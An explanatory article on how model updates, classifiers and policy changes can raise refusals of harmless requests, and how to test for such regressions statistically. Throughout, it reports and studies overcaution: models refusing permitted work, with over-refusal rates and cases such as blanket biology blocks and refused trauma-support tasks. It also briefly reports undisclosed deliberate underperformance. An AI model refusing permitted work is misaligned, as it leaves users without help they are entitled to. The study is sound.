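# When AI model updates and policy changes make models refuse more harmless requests

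## What counts as a regression in over-refusal?

Developers train chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and add filters for the same purpose. The training and filters also stop some harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a stuck process or a nurse's question about overdoses. Developers have reduced this fault a good deal since 2023, but they change their systems often, and occasionally a change makes refusals of harmless requests more common again.

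A developer ran into such a change in May 2025. His app used Gemini to turn survivors' written accounts of rape and other trauma into structured reports for the police or a therapist. After Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model stopped engaging with the survivors "even with every filter disabled", he wrote on Google's developer forum in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*.

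A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request, whether it comes from the model or from a filter around it. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request that the provider's own rules allow. A regression is a rise in over-refusal on comparable requests from one version or date to a later one. The developer says his app suffered a regression, but this is one person's testimony, not a measurement.

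The words "all or part" matter because many refusals are partial. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. They sorted the replies into direct refusal, safe partial compliance (flagging a concern but still helping) and full compliance. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, complied with 87.53% of the questions on a plain count of compliance against refusal. When the researchers counted safe partial answers as useful, its score was 99.66%. So a new version that hedges more can look worse than the old one or much the same, depending on how the tester classifies hedged answers.

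Whether a request is harmless is also a judgement. Zhang and colleagues left it to human annotators, and kept the questions that seemed sensitive but that a model could safely answer given enough context. Other annotators would presumably have judged some questions differently. Adding the provider's own rules to the definition helps because they provide a second standard that doesn't depend on the tester's judgement.

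A negative flip is a request that the old version answered properly and the new one refuses. A new version can produce many negative flips and still refuse less overall. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmless requests, it answers 30 that its predecessor refused and refuses 10 that its predecessor answered. The over-refusal rate falls by two percentage points, but if all 10 newly refused requests come from nurses, the update is a regression for nurses.

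Refusals of harmless requests have generally become less common. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, found that GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of open-ended questions and the much newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or roughly 16 and 2 of 3,600 answers. On XSTest, an older set of 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, Zhang and colleagues reported an average refusal rate of 12.10% in 2025, while Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found rates of 0.4% to 2.8% in August 2026. The two studies used different models and judges, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the drop. The models Jordan tested still refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the harder FalseReject questions. One exception to the trend is Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 91.7% of the benign biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), a failure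 that an average over all subjects could easily hide.

### Where a change can raise refusals

A hosted chat model has several parts, and the provider can change most of them separately.

| Place | What the provider changes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets, usually by releasing a new version | A refusal in the model's own words, often polite, sometimes with a partial answer |
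| System prompt | Instructions that the provider or developer gives the model and the user usually does not see | Again a refusal in the model's own words |
| Safety classifier | A separate, smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous | An error message, an empty reply, or an answer that breaks off |
| Routing | The rule that decides which model answers a request | A switch to a weaker model, with or without a notice |
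| Written policy | The rules on what the provider allows | Nothing directly: the change arrives through one of the other parts |

The wording of a refusal is a weak guide to how often a model refuses, and users may well think a new model is stricter when only its tone has become curter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that OpenAI's refusals moved from apology towards moral judgement and redirection between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3. Anthropic's models also came to apologise less.

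Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who connect their own software to a model, describes three kinds of refusal. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier stops the answer, the response carries a refusal marker. When the input fails an automatic check, the developer gets an error code. A classifier's refusal is technically a successful response, so a company that monitors only its error rate will not notice even a large increase in such refusals.

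With other products, the block looks like a technical fault. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro errors out with "The provider refused to serve..."*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported getting an error message instead of an answer while using Gemini to analyse a simple data file from a financial order book. Other models handled the file. The error was intermittent, which made it even harder to tell whether the cause was a content filter or a bad connection.

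Refusals often come from a classifier around the model rather than the model itself, so it helps to find out which one refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult but harmless prompts, Jordan found that Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The gap was larger with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In the system card, the report of test results that accompanies a model, Anthropic recorded very low over-refusal by the model in the areas it had tested. But at launch the classifiers around the model blocked almost all biology questions, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

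System prompts can change a model's behaviour without retraining. The same system card describes worse responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely dealt with by editing the system prompt of its claude.ai app. An edit could just as easily make a model more reluctant. It would affect people who use the app but not developers who access the model directly, so two users of the same model could honestly disagree about whether it had changed.

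Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Some providers soften the effect of false positives with fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use its service can switch this on, and without it they get an empty reply. Once a conversation has fallen back, later messages in it usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one false positive can affect many answers.

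Policy is the hardest part to observe from outside. A block message that cites a rule is poor evidence that the user broke the rule, or that anyone rewrote it. In a sample message for developers, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cites Anthropic's Usage Policy as the reason for blocking a cybersecurity request, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the same category.

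### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider promises not to change. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at different snapshots. In November 2023, OpenAI's alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed at a snapshot from 13 June, and OpenAI gave notice that it would switch the alias to a newer one on 11 December, according to documentation that a developer copied into the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). Anyone using the alias had about five weeks to test the replacement.

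Some aliases switch models without a set schedule. For example, chat-latest follows whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on 24 June 2026. Developers can also struggle to find out later when an alias changed. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer had to ask when gpt-4o began pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Without that date, nobody can match a jump in refusals to the change that may have caused it.

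A silent update is a change a provider makes to a deployed system without telling users beforehand. A reply under the trauma-survivor post accused Google of making one by redirecting a dated model name, which developers took for a snapshot, to the newer version.

Even a real snapshot protects a developer only partly, because the provider promises to keep the model fixed but can still retune the classifier in front of it. Snapshots also expire. In *Clarification needed*, an OpenAI customer reported that the company had notified developers it would shut down four dated GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. Staying on the old version is useful for postponing the change, but the developer eventually has to deal with it.

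### Changes that resemble a regression

Some new refusals are correct, so a change in refusal rate means little without knowing what people asked for. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested successive models on the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to draw out harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less often than their predecessors, and Alibaba's Qwen Omni refused somewhat more often than Qwen VL Plus. Qwen's increase is not evidence about over-refusal, because the prompts sought harmful answers. Claude's decrease was not clearly an improvement, because its harmful answers rose from under 3% of prompts to nearly 20%.

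A model can also get worse at a task, or do it less thoroughly, without refusing anything. Users tend to report these problems together with refusals. In *Urgent Feedback*, a fiction writer complained to Google that Gemini's filters flagged legitimate stories and that its prose had become boring. Only the first complaint concerns refusals. Some models also decline factual questions because they are unlikely to answer them correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to refuse more often where a correct answer was harder to produce. A newer model that declines more questions for this reason has not become more cautious about safety.

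To a user, a hidden restriction looks exactly like a lack of ability. At its launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with the development of advanced AI models, and Anthropic did not show users when this happened, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. This is closer to refusal than to inability, because the provider is withholding help on purpose, but an outsider would struggle to count it. Anthropic apologised within days and said it would make the restriction visible.

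The third source of confusion is a provider deliberately narrowing what it allows. If a provider changes its rules to stop serving some kind of request, the resulting refusals are not over-refusals, because the new rules require them. They may still be unwise, and a user may have lost something valuable.

The biology block on Fable 5 is a hard test of that distinction. Anthropic knew it was stopping harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon, that dangerous requests can look like ordinary research, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company chose a very broad classifier instead and sent flagged requests to an older model.

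There is a decent case against calling this a regression, since nothing malfunctioned. The older model still answered biology questions, and a notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now", as NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported. One could therefore see the lack of biology answers as a limit on what Fable 5 offered rather than a defect.

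But Anthropic's own explanation doesn't fit that reading. The company called the harmless questions it had blocked false positives, which makes sense only if it had no objection to the questions themselves. It also described a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that a provider deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. A question about how cells work fell inside the margin because the classifier could not reliably tell it apart from something worse. When Anthropic later retrained the classifier, it let many such questions through but, as a matter of policy, kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it considers usable for good or harm. Refusing the cell question was over-refusal, and it was a regression for a user who had moved from the previous model to Fable 5. Fallback reduced the damage, but the user still didn't get an answer from the model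 they had chosen.

The absence of a malfunction does affect how the regression is labeled. A regression is intended if the provider knew beforehand that the change would block harmless requests and made it anyway, and unintended if the provider did not expect this. To fix an intended regression, the provider has to decide that it can accept a narrower safety margin, whereas fixing an unintended one starts with finding the cause.

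The best evidence of whether a regression was intended is what the provider said at the time, before it had much chance to revise its account. There is good evidence of this kind for Fable 5, because the day after the release an Anthropic spokesman said the company had found it necessary to be "overly conservative" about biology, according to Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. But one change can have both intended and unintended effects. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, told Mint that Fable 5 would not even respond to "hello", and he suspected that the biology in his chat history was to blame. Anthropic meant to block biology broadly, but it probably did not mean to block greetings. In the case of the trauma-survivor app, Google confirmed that it knew of the complaint but did not explain the change, according to Techzine's *Google's new AI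 model harms victim support*, so whether that regression was intended remains unknown.

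## How can a real rise in refusals be told from noise?

A provider's intentions matter only if refusals actually rose, which can be hard to establish because a chat model may refuse a request and then accept the same request in a new chat, with no update in between.

In July 2026, a technology writer was using Claude Sonnet 5 to plan a short story in which aliens produce lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims, according to Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026). Claude refused, and kept refusing after the writer explained that the work was fiction. When the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, it went along with the story. If the successful chat had come first, with an update between the two, the writer would reasonably have blamed the update for the refusal.

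Chat models write replies in small pieces of text called tokens. They usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. If the first few tokens happen to begin a refusal, the rest of the reply will usually continue it. Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of this variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers process many users' requests together, and that the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the model's calculations. When the researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

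Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 20% of the time. Someone who sends it once before an update and once after has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of getting an answer and then a refusal, even if the update changed nothing. If 10,000 people did this, about 1,600 would see what looked like a regression. Another 1,600 would see a refusal disappear, but they'd have little reason to complain.

### A fair comparison

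To find out whether refusals rose, a tester should send the same harmless prompts to the old and new versions of the model, several times each and with the same settings. The same judge should then decide which replies from both versions are refusals.

The tester needs to choose the prompts before seeing how the new version handles them. A set built from users' complaints will show a rise even if nothing has changed, because prompts enter the set when the new version refuses them. Kaplan (2026) addressed a similar problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In a preliminary run, training a model on harmful medical advice lowered its score on one trait by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that trait, and the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a trait because it showed a large effect.

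Test settings can affect refusal rates as much as an update does. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on correct medical advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off in both models, the trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original's. With reasoning on, it was 9 points lower, which was within the noise. The same model can also behave differently in an app and through an API, the connection that developers use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API.

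Conversation history has to stay constant too. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed four weeks of conversations between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. With some distressed users, the chatbot increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. The researchers counted these replies together with pushback, so they did not measure refusals alone. Still, a user could easily mistake the effect of accumulated history for a stricter new version.

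The judge, often another AI model, doesn't have to be perfect. Kaplan argues that its errors cancel out as long as it makes the same ones before and after the change. This is a good reason to use one judge, but the argument fails if the new version refuses in a different style. For instance, a judge that relied on apologies would miss more of OpenAI's newer, less apologetic refusals and might report a fall in refusals that never happened. A tester can guard against this by checking a sample of each version's replies by hand. Saving all the replies and scoring them together also guards against updates to the judge itself.

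### Why the pairs matter

Because both versions receive the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that the old version refuses 10 of 250 harmless prompts and the new version refuses 18:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old version answers** | 228 | 12 |
| **Old version refuses** | 4 | 6 |

The 12 newly refused prompts are the negative flips, and their share of all 250 prompts, 4.8%, is the negative flip rate. The refusal rate rose by only 3.2 percentage points, from 4% to 7.2%, because the new version also answered four prompts that the old one had refused.

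The exact McNemar test checks whether such a rise could easily be chance. It ignores the 234 prompts on which the versions agree, since they don't show which version refuses more. If the update made no difference, each of the other 16 prompts was as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss. Sixteen fair tosses give a split of 12 to 4 or something more lopsided, in either direction, about 7.7% of the time. The p-value is about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test neither establishes a rise nor rules one out.

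A common approximation to the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.046 on the same numbers, just under the threshold, so it is better to use the exact version with so few flips. Ignoring the pairs and comparing only the totals gives about 0.12. The paired test is generally more powerful because it controls for the difficulty of each item, which is the reason *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, gives for using it.

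If the test used 2,500 prompts and the proportions stayed the same, 120 prompts would be newly refused and 40 newly answered. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a billion tries, so the rise would almost certainly be real.

The extra prompts have to be different ones, though. Running the original 250 prompts ten times each produces 2,500 pairs of replies but still covers only 250 prompts. If a few of them touch on a subject that the new version is more likely to refuse, repeating them counts the same few problems ten times. Kaplan had a similar problem with six paraphrases of each question. Replies to the paraphrases were similar, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so Kaplan treated the question, rather than the individual reply, as the unit of evidence.

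Repeated runs also show which flips are real. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 had to reject 18 flawed items. It rejected nearly the same number each time, 9 and then 8, but its verdict changed on seven items. It stopped rejecting four and started rejecting three others. The test measured technical judgement rather than refusal, but refusals can flip in the same way. If the old version refused a prompt once in ten runs and the new version refuses it nine times in ten, that is a convincing negative flip. If the counts are four and five, the difference could easily be noise.

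### How many prompts are enough?

Small rises from a low starting rate are very hard to detect. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For separate sets of prompts, the number needed per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To tell 0.1% from 0.2%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 prompts per version. The number falls quickly as the starting rate rises, even though every row below shows a doubling:

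| Old refusal rate | New refusal rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Pairing can reduce these numbers, though it is hard to predict by how much. In the best case for the first row, the new version refuses every prompt the old one refused plus some others, and about 7,900 prompts are enough. If the two versions' refusals are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed.

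On XSTest, a standard test, some recent models refuse only one question out of 250, so if the next version refused two, nobody could tell whether anything had changed. Harder sets such as FalseReject avoid this problem because current models still refuse a sizeable share of their questions. But those questions are deliberately difficult, so a provider that saw refusals rise from 20% to 40% couldn't tell how many ordinary users would notice. Measuring that would require a very large sample of ordinary requests, which providers have in their logs but outsiders mostly don't.

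### Testing the test

Kaplan's paper is about disposition drift, his term for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Studies of drift often report a single rate before and after a change. Kaplan compares this to using an uncalibrated laboratory scale, and proposes checking the measurement on a model that hasn't changed.

In what Kaplan calls a null test, each version of a model answers every question twice, in two independent samples. The true difference between the samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions and configurations of two small open models. On the questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. For refusals of harmful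 requests, the interval wrongly excluded zero in none of the 40.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. This equals 2.8 standard errors (a standard error measures how much a result varies by chance). For the two larger sets of questions, each with 30 questions in six paraphrases, the smallest detectable change was roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For the set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2% to 16% from the judge, so a better judge would have helped much less than more questions.

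Knowing a test's resolution also makes a negative result more informative. Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected. Without that figure, a provider that finds no significant rise can easily report that refusals have not increased, even if its test could detect only a very large rise. For over-refusal, "any rise is probably below two points" would be far more useful to customers than "no significant change".

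In Kaplan's review, earlier studies of deployed models look weak because none stated its resolution. The 2023 study of ChatGPT came closest to a null test, finding that the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. Kaplan also shows that many reported differences are weak. To tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and more if several replies come from the same question.

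In his own experiments, he changed the models himself by further training and did not test any provider's updates. He also measured refusals of harmful requests, where refusing is correct. The method would work just as well with harmless prompts, but his results do not show how often updates cause over-refusal.

Kirgis and colleagues, whose study is included in Kaplan's review, tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October 2025. They compared the results with mid-August data from SpiralBench, an existing test of how chatbots handle delusional or conspiratorial users. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts and the same alias, gpt-5-chat-latest. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones about tenfold. By October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones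 to a similar degree.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but so large a reversal is unlikely to be noise. A difference in how the researchers ran the two rounds is also an unlikely cause, because they tested ChatGPT-4o in both and its results barely changed. The evidence that ChatGPT-5 changed while keeping the same name is therefore fairly strong.

But Kirgis and colleagues did not measure refusals. They graded eight behaviours, and the closest to refusal were pushing back against the user and redirecting the conversation to safer topics. A model can do either without declining a request. Because the simulated users were voicing delusions and conspiracy theories, more pushback may well have been an improvement. The retest is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT-5 became over-cautious.

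### Regression testing

Software developers have long used regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to a program to check that what used to work still does. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued that developers who build on hosted language models need something similar, but that the usual approach doesn't transfer directly. One failed test in ordinary software points to a bug, but a language model will change some of its answers after almost any update, so developers can't treat every changed answer as a bug.

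One case study used five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers treated each pair of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even in cases where overall accuracy rose, the newer model got at least one comment wrong that the older one had got right 87.9% of the time.

Randomness cannot easily explain all of these flips. The researchers estimated each model's confidence by asking it the same question 20 times, and found that the model was completely consistent on 63.8% of the newly wrong answers. Repeated runs can separate changes like these from noise.

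The damage was also uneven. In a set of discussions from the software site GitHub, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing slices (groups of similar cases) instead of single answers or the overall average. For refusals, a slice might be nursing questions or security work. This is good advice, but testing many slices makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks 20 independent slices at the 5% level has up to a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when nothing has changed. Standard corrections for multiple tests reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence from each slice, which takes more prompts.

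*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) credits the negative flip rate to a 2021 paper on classification. The study, much of it done at Apple, extended the idea to language models that developers had adapted to particular tasks. It also proposed a way to reduce negative flips when a developer moves to a new base model. A small add-on learns from both the old and new versions. During training, it learns to match the new version where the add-on's prediction is correct and the old version where it is wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

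Echterhoff and colleagues measured correct answers rather than refusals, but one of their arguments applies to both. They say consistency between versions has some value even when both are wrong, because users learn to work around a model's mistakes. For example, a security researcher may have found a wording that reliably avoids a mistaken refusal. If an update makes the model refuse that wording, the researcher is worse off even if the overall refusal rate stays the same.

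More recent work also covers refusals. *RADE* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of requests after each update and calculating the share whose outcome has changed, for instance from an answer to an abstention. In the 250-prompt example, this share would be 6.4% (16 prompts). The paper rightly treats the number as a reason to inspect the changes rather than as proof that the model got worse, since some changes may be improvements. The number would be more useful alongside a null test. If the old version gives different outcomes on 6% of prompts when rerun, a 6.4% change after the update is no cause for concern.

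*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) shows how easily a small check can mislead. In manual tests of several Claude models on programming tasks, some newer models returned empty results on one task because of security concerns, while an older model completed it. That may be a real negative flip. In another case, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but a single failure is weak evidence for that because ordinary randomness could have produced it.

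Other researchers try to detect any change in a model, whatever its effect on the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test that must balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. Chauvin and colleagues request a single token and track the probabilities the model assigns to the options for that token. In their experiments, this could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the alternatives they tried. They monitored 189 live services for over four months and found likely changes at several providers.

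Such monitoring could let outsiders date a change that the provider never announced, but it would not show whether refusals rose. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, return the probabilities it needs. It would probably also miss a retuned safety classifier, since a filter around the model can block more requests without changing the model's probabilities.

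### Complaints, ratings and anecdotes

Outsiders rarely have paired tests and often have to rely on complaints, which record newly refused requests but almost never newly answered ones. In the 250-prompt example, they would see the 12 new refusals but not the 4 newly answered prompts or the 228 that were answered both times. Complaint counts, such as the GitHub tallies from the coding-assistant dispute of early 2026, also rise when a product gains users or a news story encourages people to post.

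App ratings are even less reliable, because a one-star review may be about the price, a login problem or dull writing. A falling average is hardly evidence of over-refusal unless someone reads the reviews and picks out those about refusals.

Readers can at least check the details in press anecdotes against each other. The Android Authority writer said that at first every other conversation seemed to meet with pushback, and suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards after the government raised security concerns about Fable 5. Later, the writer deliberately tested the limits and met real pushback in only one of about six chats. Even if half of all such chats still met with pushback, a sample of six would include one case or none about 11% of the time. The article therefore doesn't establish that Claude became stricter or that it later relaxed.

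The writer also found Claude Opus 4.7 among the least troublesome models, but it refused most of the biology prompts in RefusalBench. These findings are compatible because the writer mostly asked about fiction, religion and philosophy, and one person's experience covers only the subjects that person asks about.

Complaints are still valuable as leads. If many suddenly appear about the same subject, or quote the same error message, a tester can work out where to look and roughly when the change happened. A complaint is much more useful if it includes the exact prompt, because other people can then run it repeatedly on both versions until the provider retires the old one. After that, they have to rely on whatever replies from the old version people saved.

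## How can an update make a model refuse more?

Refusals can rise because the model was retrained, a filter became stricter, a new model follows an old instruction more literally, or requests now go to a different model. A tester who confirms a rise therefore still doesn't know its cause. Training is the best understood of these causes because researchers can retrain small open models and measure what changes. They can't run the same kind of experiment on the filters around ChatGPT or Claude, so much of the reasoning about filters relies on arithmetic.

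### What refusal training teaches

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. But most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents includes the words "office" and "cabinet", and the training example doesn't mark which part of the request justified the refusal.

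Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how much of this harmless wording a model learns to refuse. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. The filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely". An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests at first and all of them after training only on harmful requests and refusals. The trained model also refused 96.4% of paraphrases that had lost much of the original detail, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

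That is an extreme recipe. Developers normally mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, and choose how much each kind counts:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary requests)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the answers in its training examples. A higher α, between 0 and 1, gives failures to refuse harmful requests more weight in the loss. With α at 0.2 instead of 1, the model refused 71.4% of the rewritten requests and 45.4% of the loosest paraphrases. A developer could therefore raise refusals of harmless requests by increasing α, without adding any training examples.

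The effect can also spread to subjects far from the original one. Xue and colleagues trained the same model on harmful requests together with about 22,000 everyday ones from Alpaca, a public training set. It then refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems and 99.1% of requests about SQL, a database language, compared with under 1% of each beforehand. The researchers note that ordinary SQL words such as "drop" and "inject" can be alarming elsewhere, but this hardly explains the maths refusals. A commercial developer would notice a model that refused nearly all arithmetic, so an effect this large is unrealistic. The effect also depended on the training method. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy, the model refused no maths problems but still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, the set of difficult harmless prompts.

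### Stock phrases and alarming words

The wording of the refusals used in training matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four small base models, which can continue text but have not yet learned to follow instructions, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but trained some models on a stock refusal followed by an explanation of the danger, and others on the explanation alone.

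With both parts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions. It declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, for example. With explanations alone, it answered 71%, with little loss of safety. Both versions complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful set. In another, the explanation-only version complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the version with both parts.

Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation cut the share of safe questions the model answered from 71% to 44%. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, so the repetition itself seems to cause some of the unnecessary refusals. Using 15 different refusals instead of one helped, but the model still answered only 55% of safe questions.

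Kim and Kim then tested individual words. They attached the stock refusal only to training requests containing a chosen word, such as "kill", and gave explanations for the rest. Afterwards they asked the model 50 harmless questions about each word.

| Word in the harmless questions | Answered, no stock refusals in training | Answered, stock refusals attached to another word | Answered, stock refusals attached to this word |
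|---|---:|---:|---:|
| drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

The evidence for any one word is modest. The drop for "kill" from 82% to 76% is a difference of only three questions, and the rate for "money" fell sharply whichever word the researchers attached the stock refusals to. But every word had its lowest rate when the refusals were attached to it, so the pattern is probably real.

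Stock phrases may have such a large effect because they come first. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal to the end of the training replies, the model answered 60% of the safe questions instead of 39%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that, even without retraining, starting the replies of Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, with "I'm sorry" led it to refuse safe and unsafe questions alike. An update that makes a model slightly more likely to open with an apology can therefore affect the whole answer.

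### Why correct examples don't always help

The obvious remedy for over-refusal is to train models on helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models trained this way still refuse some of these requests, and Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*.

The researchers first looked at how a model represents requests internally. Each layer of a language model turns the request into a long list of numbers, and later layers build on earlier ones. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use only those numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. In Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023, the probe did best at layer 13 of 32. Given one request of each kind, it would rank the harmful one as more dangerous about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.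 By layer 29 this had fallen to 68%. The model apparently had useful information about the difference halfway through, but much of it was harder to recover near the end, where the model chooses its words. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

The second part of the explanation is that harmful requests paired with refusals push a model's weights in very similar directions, so their effects accumulate more readily. Chen and colleagues found this by comparing gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the weights. Ten directions accounted for 78% of the combined strength of 200 gradients from these harmful examples, compared with 29% for ordinary requests with helpful answers. The similarity of refusals to one another explains only part of this difference, because pairing ordinary requests with the same refusals gave 57%.

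To see what this does to a harmless request, Chen and colleagues define a refusal margin:

m = log P(refusal | request) − log P(helpful answer | request)

A positive margin means that the model finds the refusal more likely than the helpful answer. After one small training step on harmful examples, the margin changes by approximately:

Δm ≈ η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here η is the step size and g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The gradients g_refuse and g_help come from the harmless request paired with a refusal and with a helpful answer, respectively. The dot product measures how much two gradients point the same way. If g_harm aligns more with g_refuse than with g_help, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one.

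A stricter version of this condition held for 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. But the predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual ones, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37. The theory describes a real tendency but leaves a lot unexplained, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that this tendency is the only cause of over-refusal.

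Helpful examples have the opposite effect, which can be stronger. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 that were harmless but sounded alarming. Its average refusal margin fell from 0.215 to −0.093, and the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts it answered rose from 26.5% to 66.0%.

The same training had a mixed effect on Gemma 7B, a small Google model. It answered more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (80.9%, up from 69.8%) but fewer of those in OR-Bench-Hard (58.1%, down from 62.3%), even though its training included correct answers to both kinds of prompt. Five training runs with different random seeds averaged 58.2% on OR-Bench-Hard, so one unlucky run does not explain the drop. The model's safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, rose from 90% to 96%.

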